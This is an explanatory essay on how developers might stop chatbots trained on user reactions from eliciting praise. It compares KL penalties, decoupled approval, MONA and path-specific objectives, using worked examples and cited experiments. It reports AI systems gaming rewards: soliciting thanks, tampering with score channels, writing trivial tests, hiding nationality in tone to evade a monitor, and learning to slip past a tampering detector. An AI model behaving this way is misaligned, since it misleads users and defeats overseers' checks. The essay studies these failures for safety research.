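Most proposed changes reduce the reward a model gets for eliciting praise, or rule out slow ways of doing it. The model still has an incentive to ask for thanks in one message and receive them in the next. A developer can remove that incentive by penalising requests for thanks, but this works only if a program can recognise those requests. The developer can instead reward a reply for the thanks it would have received without the request, but someone has to estimate what those would have been.

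### Limits on how far training goes

The size of a KL penalty depends on how rare a kind of reply was before training, not on whether the reply is harmful. Suppose 2% of a model's replies ask for thanks, and training makes every reply ask without changing anything else. The divergence is then log(1/0.02), or about 3.9, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.20. This roughly cancels the 0.20 that asking adds to a good answer's chance of thanks in the invented example with four kinds of reply. If half of the replies had asked from the start, the penalty would be only 0.03 and would do little to stop the habit.

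In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of distance isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that developers can't easily choose the penalty's strength if they can't detect the reward hacking it is meant to limit.

Early stopping requires developers to detect when replies start getting worse. In the four-reply example, the share of good answers keeps rising as β falls from 0.2 to 0.02, while requests grow from 4% of replies to nearly all of them. An expert who graded only the answers would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop training.

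Quantilisation sets a firmer limit. The model picks at random from, say, the top tenth of the replies it would have given anyway, ranked by reward, instead of looking for the best one. No reply can then become more than ten times as common as before. In the example, requests would rise from 2% to 20% of replies, and poor answers from 9% to 10%. The developer still has to decide how large the top group should be, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues consider difficult.

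### A reward model that keeps less information

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to stop a reward model from relying on irrelevant details, such as length, by making it compress each reply into a short internal code. If X is the text of the replies, S the code and Y the record of which reply people preferred, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

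where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The code should therefore predict the preference while carrying as little other information about the text as possible. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims.

The researchers then compared the codes of replies written before and after reinforcement learning. Replies that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking tended to lie far from the starting model's replies. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance

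$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where μ is the average code of the starting model's replies and Σ describes how those codes vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the starting model's replies hardly varied. During training, the researchers subtracted a multiple of this distance from the reward.

Developers can use the same distance to decide when to stop training. If the starting model's codes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a program can flag replies that lie farther out than 99% of ordinary replies would. A growing share of flagged replies suggests that reward hacking is getting worse.

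The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the replies of a Llama-2-7B model trained with both the new reward model and the distance penalty. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Opponent trained with | Prompts testing helpfulness | Prompts testing harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Standard reward model and KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
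| New reward model alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| New reward model and KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

The competing models seem to have done better on harmlessness and worse on helpfulness when trained with a KL penalty, which fits Miao and colleagues' complaint that the penalty restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. With the new reward model, adding the distance penalty improved helpfulness only slightly. GPT-4 both labelled the reward hacking and judged these comparisons, so a habit that it rates highly could be mistaken for an improvement.

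These reward models learned from annotators' choices between replies. If they were trained on user reactions such as thanks or hearts instead, compression would not remove the incentive to elicit those reactions. Asking for thanks predicts thanks, and "Glad that helped!" predicts hearts, so a compressed representation trained to predict these reactions would tend to keep information about both. The distance penalty might discourage requests for thanks if the starting model rarely made them, but probably not if it often ended replies with "Was this helpful?"

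### A weighted sum or a threshold?

Developers can also combine user reactions with another measure of quality. The usual way is a weighted sum, as in Meta's experiment with hearts. Developers can instead require a minimum level of helpfulness and use reactions only to choose among the replies that reach it.

Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies to a very obliging user whose bread comes out dense. The scores are invented, and each reply's total is 0.7 times its helpfulness score plus 0.3 times its thanks score.

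| Reply | Helpfulness | Chance of thanks | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the flour as the cause | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Misses the flour and asks for thanks | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.695 |

The worse reply scores higher under the weighted sum because its 0.7 lead in thanks can offset a helpfulness deficit of up to 0.30. It would score lower if the weight on thanks were below about 0.26. With a helpfulness threshold of 0.8, only the better reply qualifies, regardless of thanks. At a threshold of 0.6, both replies qualify and the worse one scores much higher, because helpfulness above the threshold adds nothing to the score.

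The threshold also has to apply to each reply. If it applies only to the average, a model can give half its users replies that score 0.95 and the other half replies that score 0.65. The average is still 0.80, and the model can give the worse replies to the users most likely to thank it for them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to divide its users in a similar way.

A well-placed threshold for every reply protects the quality of the answer, as far as the grader can judge it, but the chatbot still has a reason to ask for praise. If it identifies the flour and then asks for thanks, its answer is as helpful as before and the request raises its score.

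### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed which action the feedback reinforces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts and then receives a score for that action, so an action that corrupts the score can reinforce itself. Under decoupled approval, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
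2. It draws another action k from the same policy, independently of a, and submits it to a supervisor without carrying it out.
3. The supervisor scores k by how good an idea it would be, including its later consequences.
4. Training uses the score to make k more or less likely, and leaves a alone.

The action a may still corrupt the channel that delivers the score. Suppose an agent chooses between honest work, which deserves a score of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. At the start, the agent picks each option half the time.

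| Action that training reinforces | Deserved score | Average score, ordinary training | Average score, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points arrive half the time whichever action the supervisor is judging. Both averages rise by 5, and honest work keeps its lead of 1. In the update rule, the corruption c depends only on a, so its average effect is

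$$\mathbb{E}[\,c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\,] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)] = 0$$

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so raising each one in proportion to its current value leaves them all unchanged.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

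| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and optimising one step at a time, before decoupling was added. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and the 6% that was left matches the rate for an agent that gained nothing from tampering. The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the test doesn't show how the method works with fallible human judges. The test also used roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

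In a chatbot, the user would receive one reply while a judge scored a different, unsent one. If the user is also the judge, receiving a flattering reply might put them in a generous mood, but this would raise the scores of all judged replies equally and cancel out. A line such as "Please rate this highly" in the judged reply would not cancel out, because it raises only that reply's score. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and their proof assumes there are none. In the example, if tampering added 10 points only when the supervisor was judging the tampering itself, it would average 10 points against 1 for honest work, as in ordinary training.

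The method also can't use the thanks users give in conversation, because users react only to the reply they received. The developer has to pay for judgments of unsent replies, and the judge has to imagine how the conversation would have gone.

### MONA: one step at a time, with approval that looks ahead

Some ways of eliciting praise take several steps. For example, a coding assistant can fix one bug, leave a second, and get thanked again for fixing that one later. If each thanks gives a reward of 1 and the later reward is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth 1.9 under ordinary reinforcement learning, while fixing both bugs at once is worth 1.

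Farquhar, Varma and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to remove the incentive for such plans. Training looks only at the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

MONA scores each step by its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. A reply that fixes every bug and a reply that leaves one both earn an immediate reward of 1. If the overseer notices the leftover bug, the reply that left it gets less approval. If the overseer misses it, the two replies score the same, so the model still has no incentive to leave bugs.

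The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. This held across ten runs of each method. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think the prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

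In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that income and expenses predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant with $355 left after a year's expenses favourably, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant's margin was extremely low. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality hardly ever triggered. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance.

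The last was a small grid world, where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA doesn't stop a chatbot from asking for thanks, because the request is rewarded in the same step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step hacks, such as sycophancy. *OpenClaw-RL* already optimises one reply at a time, which doesn't discourage requests for thanks.

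How much MONA can prevent depends on what counts as a step. If a developer treats a whole conversation as one step, the model can leave a bug, fix it later and collect both rewards within that step. The MONA paper recommends steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. Even then, the model still gains by making a step look more useful to the overseer than it is.

The forecast must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the trained model learned to pass nationality to the copy through its tone. This is a reason for caution about the delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues tested. A rating based on the outcome can expose a false claim about a television, but it also rewards anything the chatbot does in the meantime to influence the outcome or the rating. A forecast avoids this risk,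 but the chatbot may already have misled the person making the forecast.

A model trained with MONA also misses good plans that no overseer would recognise as good. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and fix.

### Paying only for effects along chosen paths

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram of causes like the two-path diagram for thanks. The designer marks some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then ignores whatever reward an action gains by changing that part. If Z is the delicate part, a the action and ā a harmless default, the agent maximises

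$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

which is the return from taking a while Z behaves as it would have after the default.

For a chatbot, Z could be the user's readiness to say thanks, and the default could be a reply that doesn't ask for thanks. A good answer that asks for thanks would then get a reward of 0.10 instead of 0.30, and a poor one that asks would get 0.02 instead of 0.20. Asking would not increase the reward, but giving a better answer still would.

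To use this objective, the designer has to know which arrows belong in the diagram and how Z would have behaved after the default. A randomised removal test can show this for one reply, but experiments are generally not enough over several turns. A request changes the user's mood, which changes the user's next message, which changes the chatbot's next answer. The score then depends on a conversation in which the request was made but the mood did not change, and no real conversation contains that combination.

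Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that a designer replace the actual Z by simulating the conversation under a trusted policy, writing a rule for how Z usually changes, or holding Z at its starting value. If the substituted value is wrong, the rewards will be inaccurate, but the model still can't gain by changing Z as long as that value doesn't depend on its action. They describe decoupled approval as a special case in which the delicate part is the mechanism that produces the reward.

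In a toy test, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted, and a person was blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and earned a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective took the long way and earned 1. It used the short path only if the person had ended up in the river for some other reason, such as a random mistake by the agent.

A second test used the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues and treated readers' interests as the delicate part. The new objective slowed the change in those interests, had little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the interests still changed, even when the recommendations were random, because simulated readers came to like whatever they saw. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless. Also, a chatbot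 whose starting model asked for thanks may keep asking even when it gains nothing by it, because this objective doesn't discourage it.

The designer's choice of Z also matters. If Z covers everything about the user's mood, a chatbot gets no reward for comforting someone who wanted comfort.

### Penalties and written rules

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a program detects a request for praise. In the four-reply example, a request gains at most 0.20, so any larger penalty removes the incentive if the program catches every request. If it catches half of them, a penalty of 0.40 cancels the gain on average. But wordings the program recognises lose 0.20 overall, while those it misses still gain 0.20, so the model learns to use wordings that go undetected.

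Uesato and colleagues saw a penalty fail in this way. They trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every case by an agent that had not trained against it. They then used the detector to penalise an agent and end its episodes early. That agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without the penalty. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

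The same penalty worked better on an agent that couldn't change its rewards by tampering, and cut its accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. This suggests combining a penalty with a change that removes the gain from asking, so the penalty only has to suppress leftover habits. Uesato and colleagues also suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system. If the detector isn't used in training, the model has less opportunity to learn what the detector misses.

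The penalty in the loan experiment probably didn't cause the model to hide nationality, so the experiment isn't good evidence that penalties teach models to hide what they do. In one run, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentions of nationality earned a reward. The model still left nationality out and hid it in its tone. The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention it.

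Some developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to flatter people or optimise for engagement, and to be engaging only as a trusted person who cares about them would be. Neither the instruction on flattery nor the one on engagement clearly covers a model's polite request for thanks after an accurate answer, because the request flatters nobody and need not prolong the conversation.

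A written rule affects training only if developers turn it into examples or scores, for instance by having a judge model score replies against it. OpenAI had published a rule against sycophancy about two months before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. To find out whether a rule works, developers have to test the trained model in conversations where breaking the rule would get a better reaction from the user.
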